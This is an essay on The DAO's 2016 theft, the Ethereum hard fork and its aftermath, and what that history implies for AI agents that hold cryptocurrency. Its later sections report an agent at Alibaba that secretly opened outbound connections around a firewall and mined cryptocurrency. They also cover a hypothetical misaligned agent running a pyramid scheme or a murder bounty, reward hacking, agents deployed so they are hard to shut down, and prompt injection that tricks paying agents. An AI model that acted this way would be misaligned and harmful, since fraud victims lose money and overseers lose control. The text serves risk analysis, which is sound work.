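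Ether owners voted by sending an empty transaction to one address for yes or another for no. William Mougayar, who writes about blockchains, explained in a comment on AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016) that each vote counted in proportion to the voter's balance, so someone with $100 of ether had a hundred times the weight of someone with $1. The DAO's own tokens did not count, and people who had never invested in the fund could take part, although Fortune (2022) described the poll as a vote by The DAO's users.

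The yes side won the vote on the hard fork with 87% of the ether voted. But holders voted with only about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence, a turnout of 5.5%, so less than 5% of all ether was used to vote for the fork. Other published turnout figures are close to this. Buterin cited 4.5% as an example of how few people take part in such polls, in a 2017 essay that Golstein (2017) summarises in *Vitalik Buterin*.

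Ethereum Classic, the project that kept the old chain going, has criticised the poll ever since. In its declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) called the poll unrepresentative and said that its organisers had first described it as unofficial, then relied on it. Ethereum Classic (2025) adds that the poll had no quorum, that voters got 12 hours' notice, and that a single holder cast a quarter of the votes. The last point matters less than it seems, because the yes side would have had more than 80% even without that holder. The missing quorum is harder to excuse, because The DAO's rules required a fifth of all tokens to take part before the fund could make even a small payment, while the poll to decide the default for moving 12 million ether had no minimum. Mougayar, who thought the poll had worked, would have preferred to require a two-thirds majority, which the yes side easily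 exceeded.

The poll did not move any money by itself. In his 2017 essay, Buterin calls this kind of vote "loosely coupled", because people still have to choose to run the software afterwards. Anyone who opposed the fork could start Geth with a setting that rejected it. But the default was to accept the fork, which had won the poll, so users who updated without much thought joined it.

Most miners worked in pools, which combine the power of many computers and share the earnings, and some pools polled their members. At Ethermine, a large pool, 75% of the mining power that voted favoured the fork, while at its smaller sister pool, Ethpool, 65% opposed it. Some members suspected an outsider had bought the Ethpool result, and one miner said a customer had rented his equipment during the vote for about 50% more than mining normally earned. Ethpool backed the fork anyway. Its operators said all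 the other major pools were doing so, and they would not risk their members' income on a chain that was likely to fail.

*From Technology to Society* reports that over 90% of mining power signalled support before the fork. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) put the share of miners on the new chain afterwards at roughly 85%. These figures are weaker evidence of consent than they appear next to the carbonvote, because they partly reflect which chain miners expected to win. A miner earns money only if other people accept the blocks, so miners have a financial reason to follow the expected winner, as Ethpool did against its own members' vote.

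### Ethereum Classic

Some miners kept running the old chain, on which the attacker still had the stolen ether. The exchange Poloniex soon listed the old chain's currency as ETC, and people bought it. By September 2016, according to Morris, the total supply of ETC was worth $119 million, making it the sixth-largest cryptocurrency. The attacker held about 5% of it, worth around $7 million, and could now sell some. The fork had reduced the proceeds of the theft to a fraction of their original value.

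Everyone who had owned ether before block 1,920,000 now had the same amount on both chains. If someone paid 10 ether on one chain, anybody could copy the signed transaction to the other and make the payment there too, because both chains used the same accounts and transaction format. Ethereum Classic's declaration accused the fork's developers of deliberately leaving out protection against such replays, at the expense of exchanges and thousands of users. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, recommended a contract that separated a user's two balances, and suggested that the old chain change its transaction format, which it did in January 2017. In the same post, he said the Foundation would put its resources into the new chain.

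The white hats also held the rescued ether on the old chain, Ethereum Classic, where it was called ETC. In August they sent 2.9 million ETC to Poloniex to exchange for ether, which Junion describes as an attempt to push down ETC's price. They had converted 14% when Poloniex froze the rest. The exchange later returned the frozen ETC, and the group set up a refund contract on Ethereum Classic.

In 2019 and 2020, attackers who controlled most of Ethereum Classic's mining power replaced recent blocks with their own and spent the same coins twice, taking several million dollars. These attacks rolled back the chain's history, which people wrongly believe the 2016 fork did. Chains with fewer miners are cheaper to attack this way, and most of Ethereum Classic's miners had left for the forked chain.

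Some miners came back in 2022, when Ethereum replaced mining with staking, in which people lock up ether as a deposit and earn income for helping to run the network. Fortune reported that miners were moving to Ethereum Classic ahead of the change. Buterin recommended it to those who preferred mining, calling it "the original Ethereum" and saying it had not betrayed the vision by forking The DAO. Ethereum Classic was still running in November 2026, on about 500 computers. It has averaged about 35,000 transactions a day over its lifetime.

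### The refunds and the unclaimed ether

Most of the money went back quickly. The refund contract opened with 11.58 million ether, then worth $145.2 million, and CoinDesk reported that investors withdrew 43% of it in the first six hours. The withdrawals took only 1,188 transactions. If each came from a different person, about 5% of The DAO's 23,574 investors had received almost half the money, because a few large investors owned so many of the tokens. These large investors included people close to Ethereum and Slock.it, and critics of the fork complained that some of those arguing for it stood to gain.

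The ordinary refunds left out the extra that late buyers had paid, which they had to claim separately from the ExtraBalance account. Other investors had sent tokens to the wrong address. The curators took charge of these cases and promised in 2016 that anything still unclaimed after 31 January 2017 would support smart contract security. Almost everyone then forgot the promise. According to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*, a pseudonymous researcher called Fade found it in an old blog post.

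On 29 January 2026 the curators announced TheDAO Security Fund, with about 75,000 unclaimed ether. Unchained's *TheDAO to Become New $220 Million Ethereum Security Fund* (2026) lists 70,500 from the ExtraBalance account and 4,600 from the curators' own account. The fund planned to stake 69,420 ether and spend the income, then worth almost $8 million a year, on security work. Original investors can still claim their money. Griff Green, who worked for Slock.it in 2016 and took part in the white-hat rescue, told Unchained that he still hears from claimants.

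Six volunteers had informally looked after the keys to these and other leftover assets, worth over $300 million, according to Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026). The DAO had promised to do without trusted managers, but for almost ten years what remained of it depended on the honesty of these six people. A board of seven, including Buterin, Van de Sande and Green, has replaced them. Soon after the announcement, white hats rescued another 50 ether, worth over $100,000, from an old DAO contract that had been vulnerable all along.

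The first grants came in the spring. EtherWorld's *TheDAO Security Fund Deploys Its First $1M* (2026) describes a pool of 500 ether, then worth about $1.09 million, to match public donations. The matching formula favours projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones. By late November the unclaimed ether was worth only $116 million, because the price of ether had roughly halved since January.

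One of the best-known applicants in a later round was the Security Alliance, which runs an emergency hotline for victims of cryptocurrency theft. It asked for $370,000 for three projects but had received $206 two months into the round, according to *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026). Donations rose to about $47,000 after a contributor complained in public, but each project was still short of the 25% of its target that it needed to qualify for The DAO's money.

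## Four readings of what failed in 2016

TheDAO Security Fund pays for work to find and prevent flaws in code, which makes sense if bad code caused the loss in 2016. Two days after the theft, Buterin, who sits on the fund's board, gave the less hopeful explanation that people can never fully write down what they want a contract to do. Some people deny that anyone stole anything, and others say The DAO was never the leaderless organization its founders advertised. Each explanation also suggests a different problem with AI agents, which have no fixed code for their decisions.

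### A mistake that better engineering can prevent

Sirer has held some version of this view for ten years. On the day of the theft, he wrote on Hacking Distributed that a secure smart contract takes the kind of care that goes into software for a nuclear reactor, while Ethereum's tools seemed better suited to ordinary web pages. By his account, Solidity had none of the features he wanted. Besides a ban on hidden actions, he wanted a language that made it obvious when a contract could change state, ensured that the contract could recover from any state, and let programmers repair a live contract.

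The history of the flaw supports Sirer, since experts had known about the hazard for nearly two years and moving a few lines would have removed it. In his 2026 essay, he calls the habits of that time "YOLO engineering", meaning that programmers worked fast, relied on instinct and expected no trouble. After the theft, he says, audits became standard practice. Researchers also began to use formal verification, a method from aerospace and military software for proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. He now thinks people know enough to build another DAO on Ethereum properly.

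Formal verification could have exposed the flaw in the split function if someone had stated the right property, for instance:

ether an investor takes out by splitting ≤ investor's tokens × ether in the fund ÷ total tokens

An investor who withdraws again during the reward payment breaks this rule, so an attempt to prove that the code always follows it would have failed and shown that something was wrong.

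But a proof only shows that a program matches a statement of what it should do, and The DAO had no such statement. Sirer himself complained in 2016 that it had no specification separate from the code and hardly any comments explaining what the programmers intended. Even with a specification, someone has to think of the right properties. The rule above would still allow the ransom attack that Sirer and his co-authors had described in May, because nobody in that attack withdraws more than a fair share.

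Sirer ends his 2026 essay by saying that technology cares only about code and not about social consensus. This is hard to reconcile with a story he tells earlier in the essay. On the day of the hard fork, after a social consensus had returned money that the code had paid out, he opened a bottle of champagne with Buterin and two colleagues to celebrate.

### A gap between the code and what people meant

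*Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (Buterin, 2016) defines theft from a smart contract as a difference "between implementation and intent". Under this definition, if a contract does exactly what the people involved wanted, a payment that looks like a theft is really a donation. Similarly, people who destroy their own ether on purpose are making a gift to everyone else who owns ether, because the rest becomes scarcer. So nobody can call a payment a theft without comparing the code to something outside it.

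Intent is too complex to write down in full. Buterin took this argument from research on friendly AI, where researchers call the problem "complexity of value" or "fragility of value". Humans care about so many things that any list leaves something out. He imagined asking a superintelligent AI to cure cancer. It gets 99.99% of the way with molecular biology, then finds that it can reach 100% by causing human extinction. If its instructions forbid killing, it freezes everyone instead, on the grounds that it could wake them up.

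Smart contracts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a programmer wants a rule that ensures nobody can steal 10,000 ether from a DAO. The rule has to allow payments that the DAO has approved, because it might want to pay someone that much for valuable work. But an investor might have manipulated the approval, so the rule also has to exclude manipulation, which the programmer then has to define. Buterin concluded that nobody can prove "fairness" as a theorem. He thought that in some cases the list of conditions would be so long that it might itself contain a bug.

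He still wanted programmers to use proofs for narrower properties, such as a guarantee that all the participants acting together can get their money out. He also wanted them to reuse standard components and expect some mistakes to get through. To limit the damage, he suggested waiting periods and expiry dates, after which a contract's owner could take any action on its behalf. The lock on the attacker's child DAO was his example of how much a delay can help.

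Buterin returned to the subject in a post on 22 February 2026. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent*, he now defines security in general as keeping a system's behaviour as close as possible to what its user intends. Even an instruction to send 1 ether to Bob can go wrong, because the user may have copied the wrong address, Bob may not own the key, or the network may have split in two. In a passage quoted on the website of the exchange MEXC, Buterin proposes that users express their intention "in multiple, overlapping ways". The system would then act only when these agree.

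This explanation has a weakness as an account of the 2016 theft, because the intent behind the split was simple. Investors who left were supposed to take one share each, which a single line of algebra can express. Buterin's own post lists known bugs in Ethereum contracts, and The DAO appears twice, once for re-entrancy and once for "much more subtle game-theoretic weaknesses" that people may not even agree are bugs. His argument about complexity fits the second entry, which covers problems like biased voting and ransom, much better than it fits the re-entrancy flaw that drained a third of the fund.

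### The code was the agreement

On 18 June 2016 an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online. The writer claimed to have studied The DAO's code, found a "feature" that rewarded splitting with additional ether, and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether by using it. The writer argued that a soft or hard fork would therefore seize legitimate property, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped with one.

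Nobody has shown that the attacker wrote this letter. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin thought the signature "looks shady" because the signature's first byte was not a standard value. But the letter's argument doesn't depend on who made it. The cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX remarked that the writer was "not necessarily wrong", since "the contract is the code itself".

The letter's best evidence is the terms on The DAO's own website. Under those terms, the English descriptions were purely educational, and the code, which "controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation", took priority wherever the two disagreed.

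Sirer had made a similar point the day before. He was "not even sure that this qualifies as a hack", because a bug is a departure from intended behaviour and nobody had written a specification of what they intended. In his view, the attacker had read the fine print better than the developers. He was sure that the developers would have kept the money if the attacker had lost it by mistake, so he thought the only consistent response was to call the withdrawal "a job well done". *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017), a study of online discussions about the fund, found sympathy for this view even among people who could have lost a lot of tokens if it prevailed.

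The slogan for this position, "code is law", goes back to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in a 1999 book that software regulates what people can do online, much as laws do. Myers argues in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that such a description of how software works is easily mistaken for a rule about what ought to happen, especially on a system like Ethereum, where writing code and acting on the world are the same thing.

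### The case for leaving the theft in place

Supporters of Ethereum Classic use the slogan too, but their best argument doesn't depend on believing the letter. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, compares the code to gravity. Someone who pushes a piano out of a window and kills a passer-by can't defend themselves in court by saying that no law of physics was broken. Likewise, the attacker's transactions were final on the blockchain, but a court could still consider the attacker a thief.

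Arvicco objects to Ethereum's users acting as the court. If they reverse one theft, someone has to decide which other payments count as thefts, whether to shut down Ponzi schemes and drug markets as well, and how the losing side can appeal. Arvicco thinks making one exception without a system for settling these questions is even worse. Other victims would ask whom they needed to know to get the same treatment, and lawyers could cite the precedent to demand more reversals. The Ethereum Classic declaration of August 2016 adds that one unit of a currency should be as good as any other, and that the fork made the attacker's ether worth less than everyone else's.

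Burns (2025), another supporter of the project, calls the slogan "a moral commitment to the permanence of truth" in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*. This is a much stronger claim than Arvicco's plain description, and harder to defend, because a blockchain can keep a true record of a theft without letting the thief keep the money, as the forked chain does.

Arvicco's reliance on the courts would have been little comfort to investors. A court can order a thief to sign a payment that returns the money, but only after someone identifies the thief. Three years later, Grimmelmann still described the attacker as unidentified in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (2019).

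### Replies to "code is law"

Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, questions whether code can have a fixed meaning of its own. His example is the programming language Python, where the expression 3/2 equals 1 in version 2.7 and 1.5 in version 3.7. Both answers are correct, because the meaning depends on which version the programmers and users have agreed to run.

An Ethereum contract likewise depends on rules that people have agreed to apply, and in July 2016 most of them agreed to change those rules. The terms quoted in the letter refer to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", but after the fork that phrase could describe two blockchains. Grimmelmann also cites the legal scholar Adam Kolber, who argues that agreeing to follow the code in this broad sense also meant agreeing to the possibility of a hard fork.

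A miner had made a simpler version of this argument on Reddit in June 2016. A copy of the post survives in a comment on the blogging site Steemit. The miner pointed out that Ethereum's own code lets each miner choose which transactions to include in a block. The miner had reviewed the attacker's contract, did not consider it valid, and had decided not to enforce it.

These replies answer the letter's complaint about a fork, but they are less effective at showing that the attacker had no right to the ether on 17 June, when only one Ethereum blockchain existed and every computer on it got the same result from the split function. Ordinary legal reasoning is more useful here. DuPont thinks that anyone with a formal understanding of law would find the letter "galling and borderline humorous", because it treats intent as irrelevant and a website's terms as more powerful than the legal system. Cohney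 and Hoffman (2020), in *Transactional Scripts*, conclude that contract law can make sense of stubborn bugs in code that carries out transactions. Levy, in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, objects that smart contracts rest on a "thin conception of what law does", since people also use contracts for purposes other than enforcement.

The DAO's own terms also count against the letter's claim that the code was the whole agreement. A legal analysis in Bitcoin Magazine quotes their warning that contributors to the software could introduce "weaknesses or bugs" that would cost investors their ether. Under that claim, nothing in the code could be a bug. The attacker could reply that the investors had accepted this risk, but accepting a risk of theft doesn't mean permitting it.

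According to *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022), a paper on expressing legal contracts in code, the "code is law" dogma on Ethereum declined with the attack. By then, most of Ethereum's users had shown that they did not accept the dogma when enough money was at stake.

### A fund that was never autonomous

The SEC had to work out who ran The DAO, because American law treats an investment as a security when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the managerial work of others. The SEC concluded in its July 2017 report that investors had relied on Slock.it, its founders and the curators.

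Token holders could vote only on proposals that the curators had cleared. Even a proposal to replace a curator needed the existing curators to approve the new address. The holders were also scattered and used pseudonyms, which made it hard for them to act together. The SEC therefore thought their votes gave them no more control than a company's shareholders have. It cited the theft as evidence, since token holders could not deal with it "without the assistance of Slock.it and others".

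In *The SEC and The DAO*, a blog post published five days after the SEC's report, finance professor Varma accepts that the tokens were probably securities but says the SEC left out vital facts. The most important is the split, which let investors who disliked the curators leave for a child DAO and choose their own. The attacker had used the same procedure. Varma also argues that the only important events in the fund's life were the attack and the white-hat rescue, and that Slock.it started neither. The rescuers held tokens themselves and acted as individuals.

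Varma also reads the hard fork as evidence against the SEC. He imagines a government that owns shares in a company, loses a shareholder vote, and then changes the law to get its way. The government has to change the law because it does not control the company as a shareholder. In his view, Ethereum's developers did much the same when they changed the network's rules. Even then, Buterin's personal influence could not stop some users from keeping the old chain.

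Varma is right that nobody at Slock.it could give The DAO orders. His point about the split is weaker, because splitting let investors leave with their own share but gave them no say over the rest of the fund. The rescuers, including Van de Sande and Green, acted in a private capacity, but they were not ordinary token holders, most of whom lacked their knowledge of the code and their contacts.

DuPont's study describes how much those contacts mattered. He had planned to observe the fund from the inside by using it to finance an orca charity, "The DAO of Whales". After the theft ended that plan, he analysed 73 sets of Reddit discussions and later spoke to Tual and Jentzsch. He found that people who had promised government by algorithm turned to personal relationships as soon as something went wrong. Within hours of the attack, George Hallam of the Ethereum Foundation had called the main developers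 into a private chat channel. They asked the big exchanges to stop trading ether, and the exchanges did so after some resistance.

DuPont calls the eventual solution "ultimately a hurried private discussion among known individuals". That description fits the first hours better than the following month, when ether owners voted in a public poll and miners chose which software to run. He also acknowledges that Reddit users do not represent all of The DAO's investors. But his interviews also complicate the SEC's account, because Tual and Jentzsch told him that before the theft they had worried about how little control they had over a fund that had grown so large.

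The SEC and Varma are partly talking about different kinds of power. Slock.it and the curators had great influence over what investors saw, believed and voted on. The curators could also block payments to contractors, but neither they nor Slock.it could stop a split. In the emergency, only people whom other developers, exchanges and miners would listen to could do something, and The DAO's rules had not given them that role.

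Other DAOs are similar in this respect. Kitzler and Haslhofer (2025) list concentrated token ownership, low participation and "de facto centralization" among the problems of DAOs in general.

### What the disagreement is about

These views differ on whether The DAO's investors had any agreement apart from the code, and on whether people's ability to step in as a last resort is a defect or a requirement.

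| View | Is there an agreement outside the code? | Should people be able to step in? |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineering mistake** (Sirer) | Yes, and someone should write it down as a specification | Yes, to repair a live contract; he had doubts about reversing payments but celebrated the fork |
| **Gap between code and intent** (Buterin) | Yes, but nobody can write all of it down | Yes, because some mistakes will always get through |
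| **Nothing stolen** (the open letter) | No | No, because reversing a payment is seizure |
| **Code is law on the blockchain** (Arvicco) | Yes, and courts can enforce it against people | Not by changing the blockchain |
| **Never autonomous** (the SEC) | Yes, in what the organizers led investors to expect | People did so anyway, and the law should treat them as managers |

Someone who believes the code is the whole agreement has no basis for calling a payment wrong, so any intervention looks like theft. Anyone who accepts an outside standard has to decide what should happen when the code departs from it. Arvicco would leave that to the courts, while Buterin would build a remedy into the contract beforehand. The DAO had no built-in remedy and the courts had no defendant, so the decision fell to whoever could persuade the network.

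### Systems without fixed code for their decisions

These writers' views have different implications for a system in which a language model decides what to pay, though most of the writers were not thinking of AI agents.

If The DAO failed because of poor engineering, an agent is harder to engineer well, since its model contains no readable rule for when to pay. Programmers can check the wallet and the spending policy around the model, so those parts would become reliable while losses continued wherever the model has discretion. Even the checked parts may not stay safe for long if, as Sirer expects, AI discovers vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them.

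If the problem is expressing intent, plain-English instructions won't remove it, though they may change the typical mistake. A contract executes as written, even in situations nobody considered, whereas a language model can often infer what a person meant. Buterin says that language models "done right are themselves a simulation of intent", and describes a general-purpose model as a "shadow" of human common sense. He would use one as an additional check but, EtherWorld reports, would never rely on it alone to determine what the user wants. On his view, AI agents would make fewer absurdly literal errors but would still need checks that don't depend on the model's interpretation.

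The letter's argument hardly works for an agent, because it depends on terms that everyone could have read beforehand, and nobody can read in advance what a model will decide. Someone who tricks an agent into paying could say only that the agent did pay, which is true of every successful fraud. Arvicco's position is easier to apply. Blockchain payments would still be final, and courts would have to decide what the agent's owner had authorised and whether the recipient had cheated.

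If The DAO was never autonomous, the first thing to ask about an agent is who runs the model, holds the key and can change the instructions. We should then expect regulators to look to those people even if the agent is advertised as autonomous, and influential insiders to improvise in an emergency unless they already have the authority and the means to act. The DAO's curators could at least read the code that moved the money, but Kitzler and Haslhofer warn that adding AI to DAOs could reduce human oversight and make decisions harder to understand.

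## The case that AI agents face the same failure in a worse form

Five days after the theft, the lawyer and computer scientist Bill Marino predicted that other contracts would fail their creators as The DAO had. In Hacking Distributed's *Smart contract escape hatches* (2016), he supported better programming languages and formal verification, but thought that a system as complicated as Ethereum would always produce situations nobody had foreseen. He wanted creators to prepare in advance a way to change or cancel their contracts, which he called an "escape hatch" and which The DAO lacked.

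Marino and Ari Juels make a related argument about AI agents in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025, revised 2026). They argue that an agent with cryptocurrency can do harm that is unusually hard to notice, stop or reverse. They consider this a new category of AI harm, one that giving an agent ordinary money does not create.

### Four properties and three kinds of harm

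The argument rests on four properties of public blockchains. No authority controls the payments, whereas banks have to identify their customers and can refuse a transfer or freeze an account. Nobody can alter a payment or a contract once the network has accepted it. Accounts are pseudonymous, so anyone can see what an address did but not whose it is. A smart contract lets strangers do business without trusting each other, because it pays automatically.

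Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm from these properties and call them autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. They illustrate all three with an imaginary agent whose owner gives it some cryptocurrency and tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme.

Autonomy here means that people may be unable to stop what the agent does on the blockchain. If the agent used a contract to take people's money, nobody could return the money or take the contract down. The agent could spend the proceeds on other harmful projects if it kept running, and the contract could go on taking money from new victims even if someone shut the agent down.

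Anonymity would make it hard to trace the contract to the agent, which could then start another scheme. Investigators might not realise that an AI system was involved. They would also struggle to find out how many other agents were doing the same thing, and so to judge how much effort to put into preventing it.

Because a smart contract pays automatically, an agent could use one to recruit help with a guaranteed payment. Whoever it hired would not need to trust the agent, or even know that it was a program. Some of them, such as companies that rent out computers, might be honest. In the worst version of the example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and publishes a contract that pays a bounty for killing them.

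Such a bounty is hard to automate because a smart contract has no direct access to outside information and needs a service to confirm whether a crime has happened. Allen and colleagues think a language model could do this from news reports. They note that the model could refuse if it had enough context to recognise the purpose, but that someone might set up a service without such safeguards.

### The parallel with The DAO

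Marino and Juels mention The DAO only in passing, but their example follows a similar course. People state a rule or a goal imperfectly, someone or something finds the gap, and the resulting payments are final.

| | The DAO | Marino and Juels's example |
|---|---|---|
| **What people wanted** | Each investor who left would take one share | The agent would make money honestly |
| **What they wrote** | Code that paid before it updated the balance | An instruction to increase the holdings by any means |
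| **Who finds the gap** | An attacker | The agent itself |
| **Who loses money** | The fund's investors | Strangers who join the scheme |

The biggest difference is that an AI agent can find the gap itself. The DAO's flaw did no damage until a person with the skill and the motive used it, seven weeks after the sale opened. An agent with a profit target looks for ways to make money from the moment it starts. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system meets its stated goal by a shortcut its developers did not want. For instance, an agent that is supposed to get as many retweets as possible might learn that the best method is to be a toxic troll. Buterin made much the same point in 2016 with an imaginary superintelligence, but Marino and Juels are writing about a kind of system people already use.

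Money helps with almost any goal, so Marino and Juels think agents with quite different tasks might try to acquire it along the way, even if their owners never mentioned it.

The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a modern language model, unlike The DAO's code, would know that people who ask it to increase their savings rarely want it to commit fraud. Marino and Juels reply that training can leave a system with goals its developers never intended. Such a system might understand the instruction perfectly and still do something else. But this is a different fault from an incomplete rule, and better instructions would not fix it.

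### What an agent adds

Marino and Juels argue that agents make the danger worse. Agents make mistakes, such as inventing facts or misusing tools, and a mistaken payment on a blockchain is as final as a fraudulent one. They can be misaligned, meaning they act against people's intentions or values even when nobody is misusing them. Many agents can also work at once, far faster than people.

AI agents can also write and publish smart contracts. The DAO was one famous contract, and people noticed within hours that someone was draining it. Agents could publish many obscure contracts, some with accidental bugs and some with deliberate traps, which would stay on the blockchain after everyone had forgotten them. Marino and Juels cite The DAO's contract as an example of how long such dangers can last, and white hats were indeed still rescuing ether from an old DAO contract in early 2026.

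They also argue that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability, like the abilities that developers test for before they release a model. They link it to nine such capabilities, including hacking, acquiring weapons and spreading to other computers, nearly always because the agent could buy what it needed. By that reasoning, a company credit card would count too, since it can also buy computers. The argument is stronger for purchases that a bank would block, or that would lead the police to the buyer, if the agent paid with a card.

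### The Alibaba research agent

As early evidence, Marino and Juels cite two agents that sent away large sums, one by mistake and one after an attack. They also report that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent, without being told to, had secretly opened network connections to mine cryptocurrency (earn coins by doing computing work for a blockchain).

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, a model for agents that write software and do other computer tasks. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred in different runs, and their timing matched episodes in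 which an agent was using tools and running code. The researchers found from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself, although they were neither requested nor needed for any of its tasks.

Wang and colleagues describe two separate behaviours. In one case, an agent connected an Alibaba machine to an outside computer in a way that can get around a firewall. The researchers also found that graphics processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency instead. They do not say that the connection was used for the mining, and they give no figure for the coins earned.

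It is also unclear which model was responsible. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* noticed that the researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, but report it in their section on data. Wang and colleagues collected that data by running several agent programs with different language models and recording what they did, so the agent that mined may have been running on ROME or on another model.

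Nobody has explained why it did so. Wang and colleagues call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* took this to mean that mining could earn a higher score, but the researchers do not report that mining raised any score. Live Science also suggested that the model might have picked up the idea from its training data. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to a request for comment.

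The episode supports Marino and Juels's claim that agents may obtain cryptocurrency on their own, even if nobody intends them to have it. It gives less support to the idea that blockchains make an agent hard to stop. An ordinary firewall detected the behaviour, Alibaba lost computing time rather than money, and the researchers controlled the machines. They later trained the model on tasks with hidden hazards and on examples of how to complete them safely.

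### Gaps in the four properties

Marino and Juels acknowledge several objections and call many of them reasonable. One is that people have more control over blockchains than the four properties suggest. Turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually requires an exchange, and many exchanges check their customers' identities. Payments are public, so investigators can sometimes trace them to a person. The companies that issue stablecoins, tokens with a fixed value in ordinary money, can freeze them.

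Software often pays with stablecoins. Allen and colleagues report that they are overwhelmingly the currency of x402, a system for automatic payments over the web, and that the issuers Circle and Tether freeze tokens to comply with sanctions. These issuers therefore have authority over the money of an agent that uses their tokens. However, a freeze helps only if someone asks for it before the money has moved on, and money launderers still use stablecoins. Marino and Juels also warn that agents could learn to choose exchanges and issuers with lax controls, as human criminals do.

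They also concede that Ethereum has been rolled back at least once. If they mean the 2016 hard fork, it erased no blocks but did return the money. The same remedy is hard to imagine for the victims of an agent's pyramid scheme. The DAO was big enough to matter to everyone on Ethereum, and its rules kept the stolen ether locked for weeks. A few hundred strangers who had each lost a little would have neither advantage.

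*Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2016) tried to give smart contracts escape hatches by adapting the ways contract law lets people change or cancel an agreement. These would help an honest author who had made a mistake, as Slock.it had. But an agent running a fraud would have no reason to include an escape hatch unless Ethereum required one in every contract, an idea Marino raised in a 2016 post.

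### Exaggerated risks and old crimes

Marino and Juels also accept that people may have exaggerated the risks of AI, or that better training may make agents safe. If so, the pyramid scheme they describe becomes less likely, because it requires a misaligned agent. Owners could still use agents to commit fraud, and some honest mistakes would still happen.

On the more extreme fears, Allen and colleagues cite tests in which AI models could copy themselves on the machine they were using. The models could also do many of the steps needed to spread to other computers, but not the whole sequence. They had particular trouble with identity checks, which suggests that the controls banks rely on can hinder agents too. These limits may not last, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every seven months.

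Critics could also say that these crimes are not new, since people have already run the scheme in the example. *Forsage* (Kell, Yousaf and colleagues, 2021), which Juels co-wrote, examined a pyramid scheme that was once the second most actively used contract on Ethereum. Its owner made over 5,000 ether, worth well over $1 million, and warnings from the Philippine securities regulator and others had little effect. Promoters presented the public code as a sign of honesty, though most investors lacked the skills to understand it.

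Marino and Juels answer that the combination is new, because human criminals do not multiply like software or commit fraud by accident. The point about accidents is more convincing. Forsage's creators ran it deliberately, whereas an agent's owner might not know that a fraud was taking place. But Forsage also depended on promotion, and Kell and colleagues thought that blocklists could slow its growth even though nobody could delete it. An agent would also have to find victims, and websites and wallet companies could make that harder.

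### Switching the agent off

Allen and colleagues raise another objection in the survey that Juels edited with Fanti. The people who run an agent can shut down its servers, which nobody could do to The DAO.

An off switch is useful only if the owner wants to use it, and in the pyramid scheme the agent is making money for its owner, as instructed. The victims would have to find out who the owner was, and Allen and colleagues think it may be unclear who legally counts as the operator of a service that an agent has set up and runs. Even if the owner turned the agent off, its contract would stay on the blockchain and keep accepting money.

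Some developers are making agents harder to shut down. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, which makes software for building agents, and the blockchain company Oasis. The partnership lets people run agents on a decentralized network of protected computers instead of on their own server. According to Allen and colleagues, how to detect and shut down an agent on such a network is an open research problem.

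### An agent with a bank card

Most of these replies are more convincing when the agent pays with an ordinary bank card. The bank knows who the customer is, and it can refuse a payment, cancel the card and often return the money. The four properties do not apply, so controls that are exceptional on a blockchain are normal for a card. The bank is also a second off switch, because it can cut off the agent's money even if the owner does nothing. The objection about old crimes holds as well, since banks already have procedures for mistaken and fraudulent payments.

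The card strengthens every reply except the one that people exaggerate the risks of AI. An agent can misread an instruction, fall for a trick or pursue the wrong goal whatever it pays with. It could also use the card to buy ether, and anything it then did with the ether would be final. The exchange that sold the ether might be the last company able to ask who was buying it.

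## The case that AI agents fail in a different way

The DAO ran fixed, public code that gave the same result every time, so it could not misread an instruction or be swayed by an emotional appeal. An AI agent's decisions, however, depend on what it has recently read and done, and other people can change them with words. On this view, an agent will typically lose money by making a mistaken or manipulated decision, which payment software then carries out correctly.

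With ordinary smart contracts, the main worries are whether the code is correct and the keys are safe. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that once an agent can pay, its owner also has to worry about whether each step was authorised. A bad trading forecast does no damage until someone acts on it, and an agent with a wallet can act on it immediately.

### Fixed code and changeable judgment

The attacker in 2016 could study the split function for weeks, knowing that it would behave the same way during the attack. Other people could copy the method, as both the later attackers and the white hats did. The repair was also well defined and required moving a few lines of code.

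A language model has no such line of code to move. Its output depends on all the text it is given, which may include its owner's instructions, notes from earlier tasks, web pages and messages from strangers. Because all of it arrives as text, the model can treat a stranger's sentence as an order from its owner. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where the agent will read them.

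The DAO was immune to prompt injection because its code never interpreted the wording of proposals. The attacker called the split proposal "Lonely, so Lonely", but any other text would have had the same effect.

An AI agent can be tricked into sending everything it has to a thief while every record stays accurate. Payment software can't detect the bad decision, because the signature and the balance are both in order. In The DAO, by contrast, the program's own record of an investor's balance was out of date when it paid.

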